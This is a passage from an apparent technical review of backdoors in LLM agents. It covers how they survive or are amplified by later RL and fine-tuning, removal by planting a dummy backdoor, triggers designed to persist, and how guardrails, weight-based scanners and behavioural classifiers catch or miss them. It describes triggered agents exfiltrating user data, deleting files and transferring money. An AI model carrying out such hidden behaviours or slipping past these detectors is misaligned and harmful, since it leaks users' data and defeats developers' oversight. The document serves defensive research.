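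$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in the group. Training makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in the others less likely.

The later training used 200 clean retail tasks and rewarded the agent only for completing them. After three passes, the task success rate (TSR) rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, with most of the gain in the first pass. The attack success rate (ASR) barely changed, falling from 99.7% to 99.6%.

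Boisvert and colleagues explain that a reward based on the outcome can't discourage a leak if the agent still completes the task. That's probably right, but the experiment didn't test it, because the trigger never appeared in the practice tasks and so there were presumably no leaks to reward or punish. They suggest that rewarding individual steps might help, but that would also work only if the trigger appeared during practice.

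Syros and colleagues also found that a short round of GRPO left their coding backdoors in place. In their setup, though, the attacker runs this training and can adjust it if the backdoor starts to fade. Hu and colleagues' pretraining backdoors survived reinforcement learning run by an unsuspecting developer.

### When reinforcement learning makes it stronger

Later reinforcement learning can strengthen a backdoor if the malicious action helps the agent earn its reward. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that makes the model send the user's question to an outside server and use the reply. The attacker runs the server and makes sure its answers are good, so the model gets more questions right while leaking the user's data with every question.

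After the poisoned fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 contacted the server in at most 0.2% of cases. Lai and colleagues then trained both models with GRPO on clean questions. Qwen made no recorded calls for 144 steps, but by step 300 it was calling the server on nearly every training question. Haiku started calling it around step 40 and reached a rate of about 98%. On unfamiliar questions the rates were lower, about 20% for Qwen and 13% for Haiku.

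Under the advantage formula, training can make such a rare action common. Suppose the model tries a hard question eight times, and only the attempt that calls the server gets it right. That attempt has an advantage of about 2.6, and the other seven have one of about −0.4 each. Training therefore strongly reinforces the call, which makes the model more likely to call the server again.

Lai and colleagues also made a version that depends on a trigger, a standard instruction for multiple-choice questions. On unfamiliar questions, Qwen's rate of calling the server rose from about 1% to 30% with the trigger and stayed at zero without it. Haiku's rates reached about 73% with the trigger and 7% without it.

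The attack works only if the training environment allows outside connections, the server stays online, and the practice questions resemble the poisoned ones. When Lai and colleagues started from a model with a 2% poison rate, the same training failed to amplify the backdoor, presumably because the model almost never made the first call. A developer could stop the server's replies from earning any reward by blocking unknown addresses during training.

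The server's replies can also change the model's behavior. In one experiment, they included an instruction for the Qwen model to copy out a recommendation for a certain brand of 3D printer. By the end, the model named that brand in 68% of its answers to unfamiliar questions about printers, up from 7%, even when it didn't contact the server. This part of the attack failed on Haiku, which refused to copy the advertisement, but Haiku kept sending out the questions.

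### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

If the developer knew the trigger, removing the backdoor would be simple: show the agent the trigger and train it to behave properly. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested a way to do something similar without knowing it. Three of them had also worked on *Malice in Agentland*. The developer goes through two steps:

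1. Choose a trigger and an action, and train the model to connect them. The model now has a known backdoor as well as the unknown one.
2. Train the known backdoor away, using traces in which its trigger appears and the agent behaves properly.

The hope is that the two backdoors depend on some of the same weights, so that removing one damages the other.

Huang and colleagues used Qwen3-8B as a tool-using assistant in simulated banking, office and everyday tasks. The triggers were the user's location, a range of network addresses, the language of the request and a very formal style. The malicious actions included deleting files, changing a password and transferring money. The known backdoor always differed from the unknown one in both trigger and action.

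They ran 115 experiments. The known backdoor failed to take hold in 15 of them. In the other 100, installing it had these effects on the unknown backdoor:

| Outcome | Reaction to the original trigger | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | Original action in under 5% of tasks, and the model mostly stops recognising the trigger | 56 |
| Rerouted | Original action in at most 5% of tasks, but the model still recognises the trigger | 19 |
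| Partly surviving | Original action in between 5% and 50% of tasks | 10 |
| Persisting | Original action in at least 50% of tasks | 15 |

The name "rerouted" comes from cases in which the old trigger sets off the new action. Suppose the attacker's backdoor makes the agent delete a folder when a request is in French, and the developer's backdoor makes it transfer money when a request is in Japanese. After rerouting, a French request may lead to a transfer. The old trigger set off the new action at least half the time in eight of the 19 rerouted cases. In many of the others, the agent recognised the trigger but rarely or never performed either action.

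Huang and colleagues report that unlearning the known backdoor then removed almost all the backdoors that had survived. The 40 runs that they list individually support this less clearly. The unknown backdoor's ASR ended below 5% in 35 of them, but in many of those runs it already worked poorly before the unlearning. The ASR ended below 5% in 21 of the 22 runs where the agent learned to carry on with the user's task instead, and in 14 of the 18 where it learned to name the known trigger and refuse the malicious action.

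#### Several backdoors at once

An attacker who controls the checkpoint can plant more than one backdoor. Huang and colleagues trained two to four into the same model, then added a known one. This erased only 28 of the 78 earlier backdoors (36%), although most of the additional backdoors that survived were rerouted or weakened. Unlearning the known backdoor still brought the attack success rate below 5% in 19 of 21 cases.

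A developer who discovers one of the attacker's triggers and removes that backdoor may still leave others in place. Directly unlearning one of the original backdoors also removed 52 of 60 others in the same models. Most of the failures occurred when the unlearned backdoor was the one triggered by network addresses. In one of those cases, a backdoor triggered by French still worked every time.

#### Recognising a trigger without acting on it

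A backdoored agent has to notice the trigger and then perform the action. Later training can stop the agent from acting on the trigger even though it still notices it. Huang and colleagues could measure the two steps separately because their poisoned traces taught the model to announce the trigger in a fixed phrase before acting. When they trained the agent to name the known trigger and refuse, it still announced that trigger every time but stopped performing the action. This result is expected, since the traces used in the later training showed exactly that behavior.

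Huang and colleagues' examination of the model's internal activity is more informative. In one agent, the malicious action had disappeared and the answer to a triggered request looked normal. But a tool that translates internal activity into likely next words still found words connected with the old trigger in the middle layers. If this is common, later training might reconnect the trigger to a harmful action more easily than it could create a new backdoor, though they didn't test this.

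A real attacker would have good reason to leave out the announcement, because it reveals the backdoor to anyone who reads the agent's output. The announcement may also have affected the results. All the language triggers shared one phrase, and all the location triggers shared another. When the known and unknown triggers were of the same type, the unknown backdoor never persisted, and Huang and colleagues suggest that the new training attached the shared phrase to the new action. A silent backdoor might be harder to remove this way. But the coding backdoors of Syros and colleagues worked poorly without some explicit reasoning about the trigger, so attackers can't always make a backdoor silent.

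#### Does the second backdoor matter?

Installing a known backdoor involves a lot of training, half of it on clean traces. Huang and colleagues don't report what happens to an unknown backdoor after the same amount of training on clean traces alone, so some of the 56 erasures might have happened without the known backdoor.

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, made this kind of comparison using chat models. Their unknown backdoors made a model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. They used 200 examples to install a dummy backdoor with the same purpose and a known trigger, then removed it with another 200 that paired the trigger with refusals. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same Llama model on ordinary refusals.

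| Unknown trigger | No defence | Ordinary refusals | Dummy backdoor, then removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 1.0% |
| Writing style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 7.1% |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 2.0% |

The percentages are the shares of requests that the model didn't refuse, out of 99 harmful ones, as judged by a keyword search. Each experiment was run only once, but the gap is large, and the method also worked on Qwen and Mistral models.

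Iwahana and colleagues think it works because backdoors with the same purpose change the model's internal activity in similar ways. If *h<sub>ℓ</sub>*(*x*) is the activity at layer *ℓ* for input *x*, they measured the average change that a trigger causes,

$$\text{TAC}_\ell(t) = \text{mean}_x\big[\, h_\ell(x + t) - h_\ell(x) \,\big],$$

and compared its direction for different triggers. A cosine similarity of 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. In the middle and later layers, two triggers of the same kind scored 0.8–1.0, and triggers of different kinds often scored 0.6–0.8.

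The dummy backdoor needs to have a similar purpose to the unknown one. When the dummy made the model insult the user and the unknown backdoor made it answer harmful requests, removing the dummy barely helped. Developers who download an agent can't reliably choose a matching dummy, because they don't know whether the attacker wants to, say, steal data or delete files. Yet Huang and colleagues removed most of their backdoors using a known one with a different action. Perhaps this worked because all the malicious actions were similar, since each interrupted the user's task to make an unrelated tool call. It may also have helped that the backdoors all made the model announce the trigger.

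### Backdoors designed for further training

Unlike the attackers discussed so far, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, took specific steps to protect their backdoors against later training. They chose the words of the trigger so that the gradients for the malicious response and for the normal task pointed in similar directions. They were trying to make the product in this section's opening formula positive, so that ordinary training would maintain the backdoor.

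They tested this on three small models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The backdoor made a model refuse to judge the sentiment of a film review. They fine-tuned each model on clean reviews, then on programming and mathematics problems mixed with more clean reviews. The specially chosen triggers still worked at least 99% of the time. Ordinary triggers weakened, with the attack success rate falling from 87% to 2% in the Llama model and from 46% to zero in the larger Qwen model. That Qwen backdoor was weak to begin with, which probably made it easier to remove.

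Training data that preserves a skill can also preserve a backdoor tied to it. The second round includes clean reviews so that the model doesn't forget how to judge sentiment, and many developers mix in old data for the same reason. In the larger Qwen model, accuracy on reviews was 81% and ASR was 67% without the clean reviews, compared with 88% and 100% with them.

Cui and colleagues also tried an older attack that edits the weights directly. It worked only about half to two-thirds of the time at first, but after both rounds of training it still worked 51–55% of the time. This is some indirect evidence that the Lazarus edit could survive a developer's fine-tuning, although the two methods change the model in different ways.

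Other attacks depend on fine-tuning. *Watch your steps* (2025) describes a model that behaves normally when downloaded but misbehaves after the user fine-tunes it on harmless data. Public collections of mathematics problems, medical questions or code can trigger the misbehaviour, which can be something like unrequested advertising. As Li and colleagues explain, the attacker simulates the user's fine-tuning while preparing the model, looking for weights that give normal answers now and bad ones after a few more training steps. Preparing a model this way takes a lot of computation, and the tests covered only models of up to 3 billion parameters.

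Once active, such a model needs no trigger, so by this report's definition it doesn't have a backdoor. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) combines the two ideas in models that process images. Its trigger works only after the user has fine-tuned the whole model. Nobody seems to have built an agent like this on purpose, but the pretraining backdoor of Hu and colleagues happened to behave similarly, becoming much more effective after clean fine-tuning.

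### Why the results conflict

Boisvert and colleagues found that backdoors in agents almost always survived further training, while Huang and colleagues found that more than half disappeared after one round. Heavy poisoning, which could have made the surviving backdoors stronger at the start, doesn't seem to explain the difference. Huang and colleagues also poisoned half their training data, and nearly all their backdoors worked close to 100% of the time at first.

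The amount of later training is a better explanation. With the optimisers that developers normally use, one update moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at most. Multiplying the rate by the number of updates gives a crude upper limit on how far a weight can move:

| Later training | Learning rate | Updates | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boisvert and colleagues, customer service | 0.000001 | about 310 | 0.0003 |
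| Boisvert and colleagues, web | 0.00001–0.00002 | up to about 700 | 0.007–0.014 |
| Huang and colleagues, installing the known backdoor | 0.00003 | about 2,000 | 0.06 |

The numbers of updates are estimates based on dataset and batch sizes. By this measure, the training in the customer-service test was about 200 times weaker than in the experiments by Huang and colleagues. Huang and colleagues also tried to install seven backdoors at the customer-service test's learning rate, 0.000001, and all seven attempts failed, so that rate may well be too low to remove a backdoor either.

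The web test is harder to dismiss, since its total is only four to nine times lower. The content of the data probably mattered more there. Nothing in the clean web pages resembled the hidden passage that served as the trigger. By contrast, the clean traces of Huang and colleagues varied the user's city across 125 places, and the agent behaved normally in each. This teaches the model not to change its behavior because of an unusual city, which nearly amounts to training it to ignore an unknown location trigger. That could be another reason why backdoors never persisted when both triggers were of the same type.

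Chance and small details of the poisoned data also affect whether a backdoor survives later training. Huang and colleagues took the five backdoors that had best survived in their everyday tasks and rebuilt them with traces from a different teacher, Qwen3.7-Max instead of Kimi-K2.5. Four of the five disappeared after the same later training. They conclude that the teacher's style affects how long a backdoor lasts. But because they chose the best survivors, some of the five had probably been lucky. Rebuilding them with the original teacher might also have produced fewer survivors, so the experiment needs that comparison.

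It would help to know how much clean training alone, with no second backdoor, is needed to remove a silent backdoor from an agent. A developer can't just train as hard as possible. In tests by Huang and colleagues, high learning rates often ruined the agent, and even their usual rate left two of seven agents able to complete almost none of their normal tasks. The developer also can't check whether the training worked, because measuring ASR requires the attacker's trigger, which the developer doesn't have.

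## What detectors catch in the data, the weights and the running agent

A developer who can't be sure that training will remove a backdoor can still try to detect one. The evidence could be in the traces before training, in the weights of the finished model, or in the agent's behavior while it runs. A detector's true positive rate is the share of poisoned items it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean items it flags. Neither rate is much use alone, because a detector that flags everything catches every attack but also flags every clean item.

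### Screening the traces

Boisvert and colleagues ran their poisoned datasets through four guardrail models, as a careful developer might do before fine-tuning. Each cell of the table gives the true positive rate, then the false positive rate.

| Guardrail model | Direct poisoning, web | Direct poisoning, retail | Environment poisoning, web | Environment poisoning, retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0.0% / 0.9% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.9% |
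| AprielGuard | 3.2% / 0.6% | 4.3% / 6.3% | 69.3% / 0.0% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% / 0.8% | 0.0% / 0.2% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% / 9.3% | 7.8% / 51.8% | 6.6% / 6.0% | 20.8% / 50.3% |

None of the four detectors caught more than 8% of the directly poisoned data. An attacker could make up for that loss by submitting about 110 poisoned traces instead of 100.

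GPT-OSS-Safeguard, from OpenAI, also wrongly flagged 51.8% of the clean retail data. Help-desk conversations are full of addresses and card numbers, and this model flags personal details whether or not anyone is misusing them. It still caught few of the poisoned traces, which contain the same details, probably because of how detections were scored. In discussing the environment-poisoned data, Boisvert and colleagues explain that a detection counts only if the guardrail flags the turn that contains the attack, and this one usually flagged a customer's message instead.

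#### Why a single step looks innocent

Boisvert and colleagues conclude that guardrails fail because they analyse inputs and outputs in isolation. Suppose a retail agent sends a customer's record to a web address. The step looks normal on its own, because the agent's list of tools allows it and shop software routinely sends such records, for example to book a courier. It is wrong only because neither the customer's request nor the shop's policy called for it. To catch it, a detector has to check the whole conversation and compare each action with what the user wanted.

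That seems right, but the experiment doesn't show how hard the fuller check would be. All four guardrails are small, and a frontier model that read each trace alongside the user's request might do much better. Running one on the 4,000 retail traces wouldn't cost much. Boisvert and colleagues list GPT-5 as a judge among their defences and print its instructions, but they report no scores for it.

A cruder check might be enough for these attacks. A short program could list every outside address in the recorded actions, and a server that nobody at the company recognised would stand out. The check would miss an attack that used only the shop's ordinary tools, such as one that sent a refund to the wrong account.

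#### Planted instructions are easier to spot

AprielGuard did far better on the environment-poisoned web data, catching 69.3% with no false alarms. These samples contain the planted notice, so a filter can look for its orders to AI agents. But on the retail data, where the planted instruction was disguised as a compliance rule, AprielGuard caught only 9.7%.

Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard caught nothing in either environment-poisoned dataset. Boisvert and colleagues suggest that the injected text jailbreaks these guardrails, overriding their safety instructions, noting that both models caught slightly more of the directly poisoned data. But the drop was at most one percentage point, and Qwen3Guard's false positive rate on clean web data fell by nearly as much. The injected text can't explain a change on clean data, so the evidence for jailbreaking is weak.

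#### How much poison survives the filter

Boisvert and colleagues argue that even the best filter would have left enough poisoned samples to plant the backdoor. They say 372 of the 1,242 poisoned web samples would remain after AprielGuard, but a detection rate of 69.3% would leave 381, so they probably rounded the rate to 70%.

The difference between 372 and 381 samples doesn't matter, but the next comparison Boisvert and colleagues make is more doubtful. They compare the 372 samples with the 225 poisoned pairs that had an effect in direct poisoning. But 225 was the smallest number that had any effect, and they report near-certain leaks only at 454. The attack success rate with 381 samples could be anywhere between the rates at 225 and 454.

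The comparison also leaves out any pages on which the teacher ignored the planted notice. If the teacher obeyed 40% of the time, there would be about 1,863 refusals alongside the 1,242 leaks. A filter that detects the leak rather than the notice would remove leaks but keep the refusals, reducing the share of leaks among these pages from 40% to 17%. The student would then probably learn to obey less often.

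For the retail data, Boisvert and colleagues calculate that 158 of the 200 poisoned traces would survive GPT-OSS-Safeguard, well above the 100 that sufficed in direct poisoning. This assumes that the developer removes a poisoned trace only when the guardrail flags the correct turn. A developer doesn't know which turn is correct and would presumably drop every flagged trace. If the 50.3% false positive rate applies to whole traces, the developer would remove about half of the poisoned traces along with half of the clean data. Around 100 poisoned traces would remain, about the number that sufficed in direct poisoning.

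Both calculations also assume that the developer deletes the flagged samples without reading them. On the web data, AprielGuard would flag 861 samples, all containing the same notice, with no false alarms. A developer who read one could search for the notice's text and remove the 381 samples that AprielGuard missed.

Even its poor retail score might be enough to expose a backdoor. Catching 9.7% of 200 poisoned traces and wrongly flagging 6.5% of 3,800 clean ones gives about 266 flagged traces, of which about 19 are poisoned. One person could read all of them in a few days. Planting a backdoor takes many similar examples, so finding a few can expose the rest.

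### Looking for a backdoor in the weights

A developer who downloads a finished checkpoint has no traces to screen. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends malware scanning as a first line of defence, but malware scanning detects malicious code in the model's files, so it misses backdoors, which contain no such code.

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, worked on this problem for several years in a programme called TrojAI, which began in 2020. The programme's final report, by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, describes two main approaches:

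- Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has reference models for comparison. In large models, the signs of a backdoor become too faint to stand out.
- Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the backdoor. It was arguably the more successful approach in TrojAI's competitions, but it takes far more computation.

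Trigger inversion is much harder for language models than for image classifiers because language models have so many possible inputs. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> five-token triggers. Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security challenge and say traditional detection methods are obsolete for them. They also found that methods developed for one kind of AI, such as image recognition, often failed on another and needed a lot of rework. That is a reason for caution about agents, since researchers have tested most of the newer detectors on chat models.

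#### Following the changes made by fine-tuning

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, avoid searching for the trigger by looking at what fine-tuning changed. They subtract the base model's weights from those of the fine-tuned model and split the difference into separate directions, ordered by size:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{fine-tuned}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

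Each *u<sub>i</sub>* is a direction in the model's internal activity, and σ<sub>i</sub> measures how strongly fine-tuning changed the weights along it. The directions with the largest σ<sub>i</sub> tend to correspond to newly learned behaviour. Zhong and Raghunathan take the top 20 from each of two weight matrices in every layer. To calibrate the detector, they run the model on normal inputs and record the range of alignment between its activity and each direction. The detector flags a later input if the alignment at even one token falls outside any of these ranges.

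Zhong and Raghunathan tested the detector on chat models that answered harmful requests when a trigger was present. In eight of nine setups, it flagged 93–100% of the triggered completions, with false positive rates below 1%. In the ninth, it flagged 67%. They believe the trigger words in that setup were too common in the calibration data, so the normal range already covered them.

The same method failed on agents because it flagged nearly everything. When Boisvert and colleagues applied it to their backdoored base models, it caught every attack but also flagged 97% of benign customer-service tasks and 100% of benign web samples.

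Boisvert and colleagues blame the calibration data. For customer service, they used 1,000 samples from the clean fine-tuning mix, which contained only 70 airline conversations. The rest of the mix was general tool-calling examples, so the airline tasks in the test looked abnormal.

The size of the calibration set may have mattered as well. If a new input comes from the same distribution as *n* − 1 earlier ones, it has a 1/*n* chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction and a 1/*n* chance of setting a new minimum. With *t* directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most about

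$$\frac{2t}{n}.$$

A 7B Qwen model has 1,120 directions at the original settings. With 1,000 calibration samples, the limit on the rate is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing even if the data match perfectly. In practice the rate should be much lower, because many inputs that fall outside one range fall outside several, but 1,000 samples is still very few.

For the web test, Boisvert and colleagues calibrated with 10,000 traces, which would bring the limit down to roughly a quarter, so sample size alone is less likely to explain a rate of 100%. A mismatch between the calibration and test data is possible, but both came from the same WebArena sites, so it isn't obvious what differed. Calibrating on clean traces from the same agent doing the same kind of task would have tested for a mismatch, but the paper reports no such run.

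A company could calibrate the detector on its own agent's traffic, but if the trigger appears during calibration, the detector will learn to treat it as normal. Somebody also has to investigate the first alarm, because the normal range widens after each one and the same trigger may pass unnoticed the next time.

The method also needs the weights of a clean base model. If the official release already contains the backdoor, as in pretraining poisoning, subtracting its weights removes the evidence. When Zhong and Raghunathan used only the fine-tuned weights, detection ranged from perfect on some models to near chance on others.

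#### Getting the model to reveal its trigger

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, make the search for a trigger manageable by taking advantage of memorisation. Models often remember examples from fine-tuning, and they found that backdoored models remember the poisoned ones particularly well. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue in 510 different ways. The model often writes out remembered training examples, some with the trigger in them.
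2. It looks for fragments of text that keep recurring in this output.
3. It puts each fragment in front of ordinary questions, scores the model's reaction and keeps the ten fragments with the strongest signs of a trigger.
4. It checks whether any of the ten makes the model behave very differently.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger. For a fragment *x* and a set of ordinary questions *P*, it is

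$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \big[\, \gamma L_{\text{attention}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{entropy}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{divergence}}(x,p) \,\big],$$

where γ, δ and ζ are weights and a lower total is more suspicious. The attention term is low when the model processes the fragment almost separately from the question. The entropy term is low when the fragment makes the model's output unusually predictable, and the divergence term is low when the model's usual answer becomes unlikely.

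The scanner found 36 of the 41 models that repeated a fixed sentence when triggered, and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough to set off the backdoor. In most cases it missed, either the second step failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or the trigger didn't make the final ten. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models its false positive rate could still be as high as about 20%.

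The scanner's first three steps need no knowledge of the trigger or the malicious behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues say this of the whole scanner, but the last step needs a way to measure bad behaviour, and they used a different measure for each of their two tasks. A developer scanning an agent would need another measure, for suspicious tool calls, and test inputs that resemble the agent's real work.

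The scanner may also struggle to extract the trigger from an agent. In the retail experiments, the trigger sits inside a tool's reply partway through a long conversation, so the model would have to reproduce everything before it first. A Lazarus edit changes a few neurons directly, so the edited model probably has no memorized poisoned examples to extract.

Bullwinkel and colleagues mostly tested triggers that were fixed phrases, and acknowledge that triggers can also depend on context. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, studied a model that quoted a *Harry Potter* villain when a user showed an obsessive love of the books. They looked for leaked examples and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned data.

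Their own method needs no leaked examples. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but gets no examples of the hidden behaviour. They then give both models a wide range of other prompts and look for those on which their activity differs most. If *h<sub>ℓ</sub>* is the activity at layer *ℓ*, one measure of the difference for a prompt *x* is

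$$s(x) = \sum_\ell \Big( 1 - \cos\big( h_\ell^{\text{copy}}(x),\, h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x) \big) \Big).$$

The prompts that score highest often resemble the trigger without containing it, which gives an investigator a clue to what it is. Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts and rated the top ten on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible ranking and a random order gets about 0.01 or 0.02. The ranking for the *Harry Potter* model scored 0.74. The ranking for a backdoor that required both a claim to work for the government and a request for a view on policy scored 0.32.

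These results are promising, but the method only ranks groups by score and doesn't determine whether a model has a backdoor. A clean model also has ten highest-scoring groups, so someone has to decide whether they mean anything. The researchers also added a few groups close to the triggers by hand, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain something similar. That is plausible for chat topics but less so for a hidden passage on a web page.

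#### Spotting edited neurons

The Lazarus attack leaves different evidence in the weights. Fine-tuning and compression change most of a model's weights a little, while Lazarus changes a few neurons a lot. If the original model is available, a defender can compare the two files and look for a few neurons with large changes. Zeng and colleagues recommend that model repositories do this for every upload that names its base model.

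They also had an AI agent build a detector that doesn't need the original. It flagged 91.4% of the edited checkpoints in their test and 9.7% of the clean ones, so Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) presents the threat as one that frontier agents can detect. These results apply to the kind of edit they tested. Backdoors trained into all of a model's weights, like those of Boisvert and colleagues, probably wouldn't show the same pattern. An attacker who knew about the detector might also be able to make the edit less obvious.

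#### If one checkpoint in 10,000 were edited

With a false positive rate of 9.7%, the detector would raise mostly false alarms in a large repository where few checkpoints have been edited. Nobody knows how many public checkpoints have edited neurons, but suppose it is one in 10,000. Among 10,000 checkpoints, the detector would have a 91.4% chance of flagging the edited one and would also flag about 970 of the 9,999 clean ones, which is about 1,060 false alarms for each true one. At the same rate, scanning the 151,448 Qwen-based models on Hugging Face would produce about 14,700 alarms, of which around 14 would be real.

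The general rule is that a flag multiplies the odds that a checkpoint is edited by the ratio of the two rates:

$$\frac{P(\text{edited} \mid \text{flag})}{P(\text{clean} \mid \text{flag})} = \frac{P(\text{edited})}{P(\text{clean})} \times \frac{0.914}{0.097} \approx 9.4 \times \frac{P(\text{edited})}{P(\text{clean})}.$$

A ninefold increase matters a lot if the checkpoint was already suspicious. For example, if one in ten unofficial copies from newly created accounts were edited, the detector would be right about half the time when it flagged one.

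Comparing each flagged checkpoint with its declared base could remove most of the false alarms. Suppose this second check catches 90% of edited models, wrongly flags one clean model in 1,000, and makes mistakes unrelated to the detector's. The 970 false alarms would then fall to about one. The agent-built detector would serve as a low-compute first filter, though a repository that already had all the original models could skip it and compare every file.

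The harm from a false alarm also depends on who uses the detector. A repository can't accuse thousands of innocent uploaders, but a retailer choosing between a dozen similar checkpoints can reject any that the detector flags. It would lose about one clean candidate in ten and avoid most of the edited ones.

Other detectors may flag some weaknesses that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop "natural trojans" by learning misleading shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can sometimes exploit these like a planted backdoor. Finding one therefore reveals a real weakness but doesn't show that the supplier did anything wrong.

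### Watching the agent at work

The third option is to check what the agent reads and does while it is running. Boisvert and colleagues tried two guardrails, Granite Guardian and LlamaFirewall, and ended a task as soon as either flagged something. This barely reduced ASR:

| Backdoored agent | No guardrail | LlamaFirewall | Granite Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct poisoning, retail | 100% | 100% | 100% |
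| Direct poisoning, web | 100% | 93.9% | 95.2% |
| Environment poisoning, retail | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Environment poisoning, web | 91.7% | 84.6% | 92.7% |

The failure on direct poisoning is unsurprising given how the researchers configured the guardrails. LlamaFirewall checked for prompt injections, insecure code and hidden characters, and Granite Guardian checked for jailbreaks, harm and unethical behaviour. A paragraph of privacy boilerplate doesn't fall into any of these categories. The environment-poisoning results are more worrying because there the agent reads a prompt injection, which LlamaFirewall is supposed to catch.

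The one partial exception was the 3B model on airline tasks, where LlamaFirewall cut the attack success rate from 36.8% to 24.8% at a 25% poison rate and from 54.6% to 36.8% at a 50% rate. Both drops are larger than chance would usually produce. But on the same tasks, the 7B model leaked slightly more often with LlamaFirewall than without it, so these results are weak grounds for relying on it.

#### Patterns of behaviour

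Another approach is to examine the overall pattern of an agent's activity rather than the content of each step. Sanna (2025), in *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, collected 1,198 traces from agents running on six language models, half of them benign and half malicious. Sanna reduced each trace to 51 measurements, such as the time between steps, the order of tool calls, the number of files read and the size of the output, and trained a classifier on them to tell malicious traces from benign ones.

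When the training and test traces came from the same language model, the classifier was right 92.7% of the time. On a different model, its accuracy fell to 49.2%, about chance. Sanna attributes the drop to differences in how the models normally behave, especially in their timing, but acknowledges that some of those differences could come from the companies' servers rather than the models.

Training a single classifier on traces from all six models and telling it which model produced each trace raised accuracy to 90.6%. Sanna recommends this for companies that use several models. But a classifier trained on the same traces without the model names reached 89.8%, a difference of about two traces in a test set of about 240. The improvement almost certainly came from the wider training data, so a company should collect examples from every model it uses.

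The study provides less evidence about backdoors in weights than its title suggests. Sanna couldn't retrain closed models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so some of the attacks put malicious examples in the agent's prompt, and the others replaced its tools with versions that copied data to an outside server. The classifier also needed training on examples of the attacks, which a developer worried about an unknown backdoor doesn't have.

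The attacks were also conspicuous. In those that used malicious examples, the agents read about 12 files per task, while benign agents read about two, and their largest outputs were six times the normal size. A backdoored retail agent makes one extra tool call in an otherwise ordinary conversation, which would be much harder to detect with these measurements.

The classifier's 100% accuracy is also puzzling, because Sanna reports only small gaps between benign and malicious traces, even on the most informative measurement for each language model. If all 51 measurements had been independent and as informative as the best one for Llama 4, simply adding up the evidence would have classified about 88% of traces correctly. The classifier may have found more complicated patterns, or it may have picked up on some difference in how Sanna collected the two kinds of trace.

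Even if the error rate is accurate, a security team would have many false alarms to review. Sanna considers a company with 10,000 agent sessions a day, 1% of which involve a backdoor. The classifier would catch 93 of the 100 bad sessions and flag 703 good ones, so staff would have to review nearly 800 sessions a day. If only one session in 10,000 were bad, they would have to review about 710 a day and would usually find one real attack among them.

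## Limiting the damage and investigating a suspected backdoor

A company that can't find a backdoor can still limit what its agent is able to do when the trigger appears. Permission and network limits work the same way however the attacker planted the backdoor, because they restrict the malicious action itself. Other measures apply earlier, to the downloaded checkpoint or the training traces, and cover only some of the threat models:

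| Measure | Direct trace poisoning | Environment poisoning | Backdoored base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on permissions and network access, human approval | Reduces the damage | Reduces the damage | Reduces the damage |
| Publisher's signature on a checkpoint | No help | No help | Exposes altered copies, but not a poisoned original |
| Comparing a checkpoint with the original model | No help | No help | Can expose small edits |
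| Record of where each trace came from | Leads back to the supplier | Leads back to the site or tool | No help |
| Approved list of sites for the teacher | No help | Leaves fewer places to plant text | No help |
| Discarding traces with unnecessary actions | Removes many poisoned traces | Removes many poisoned traces | No help |

### Permissions and network access

Zeng and colleagues point out that the damage from their neuron-editing attack depends on the agent's permissions, not the size of the edit. If the agent has a command line, network access and stored credentials, an attacker who triggers it can do roughly what someone logged in as the user could do. OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, two widely used open-source programs for running agents, give agents this access by default. The researchers advise companies to keep credentials, sensitive files and production systems out of the agent's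 reach unless it needs them, and to log its commands, file changes and network calls.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, similarly recommends narrow permissions, human oversight of major actions, monitoring, adversarial testing, and network access only to approved destinations, according to 林 (2026) in *加國 Cohere 揭露：阿里巴巴 AI 模型曾嘗試連線北京伺服器 引發資安疑慮*.

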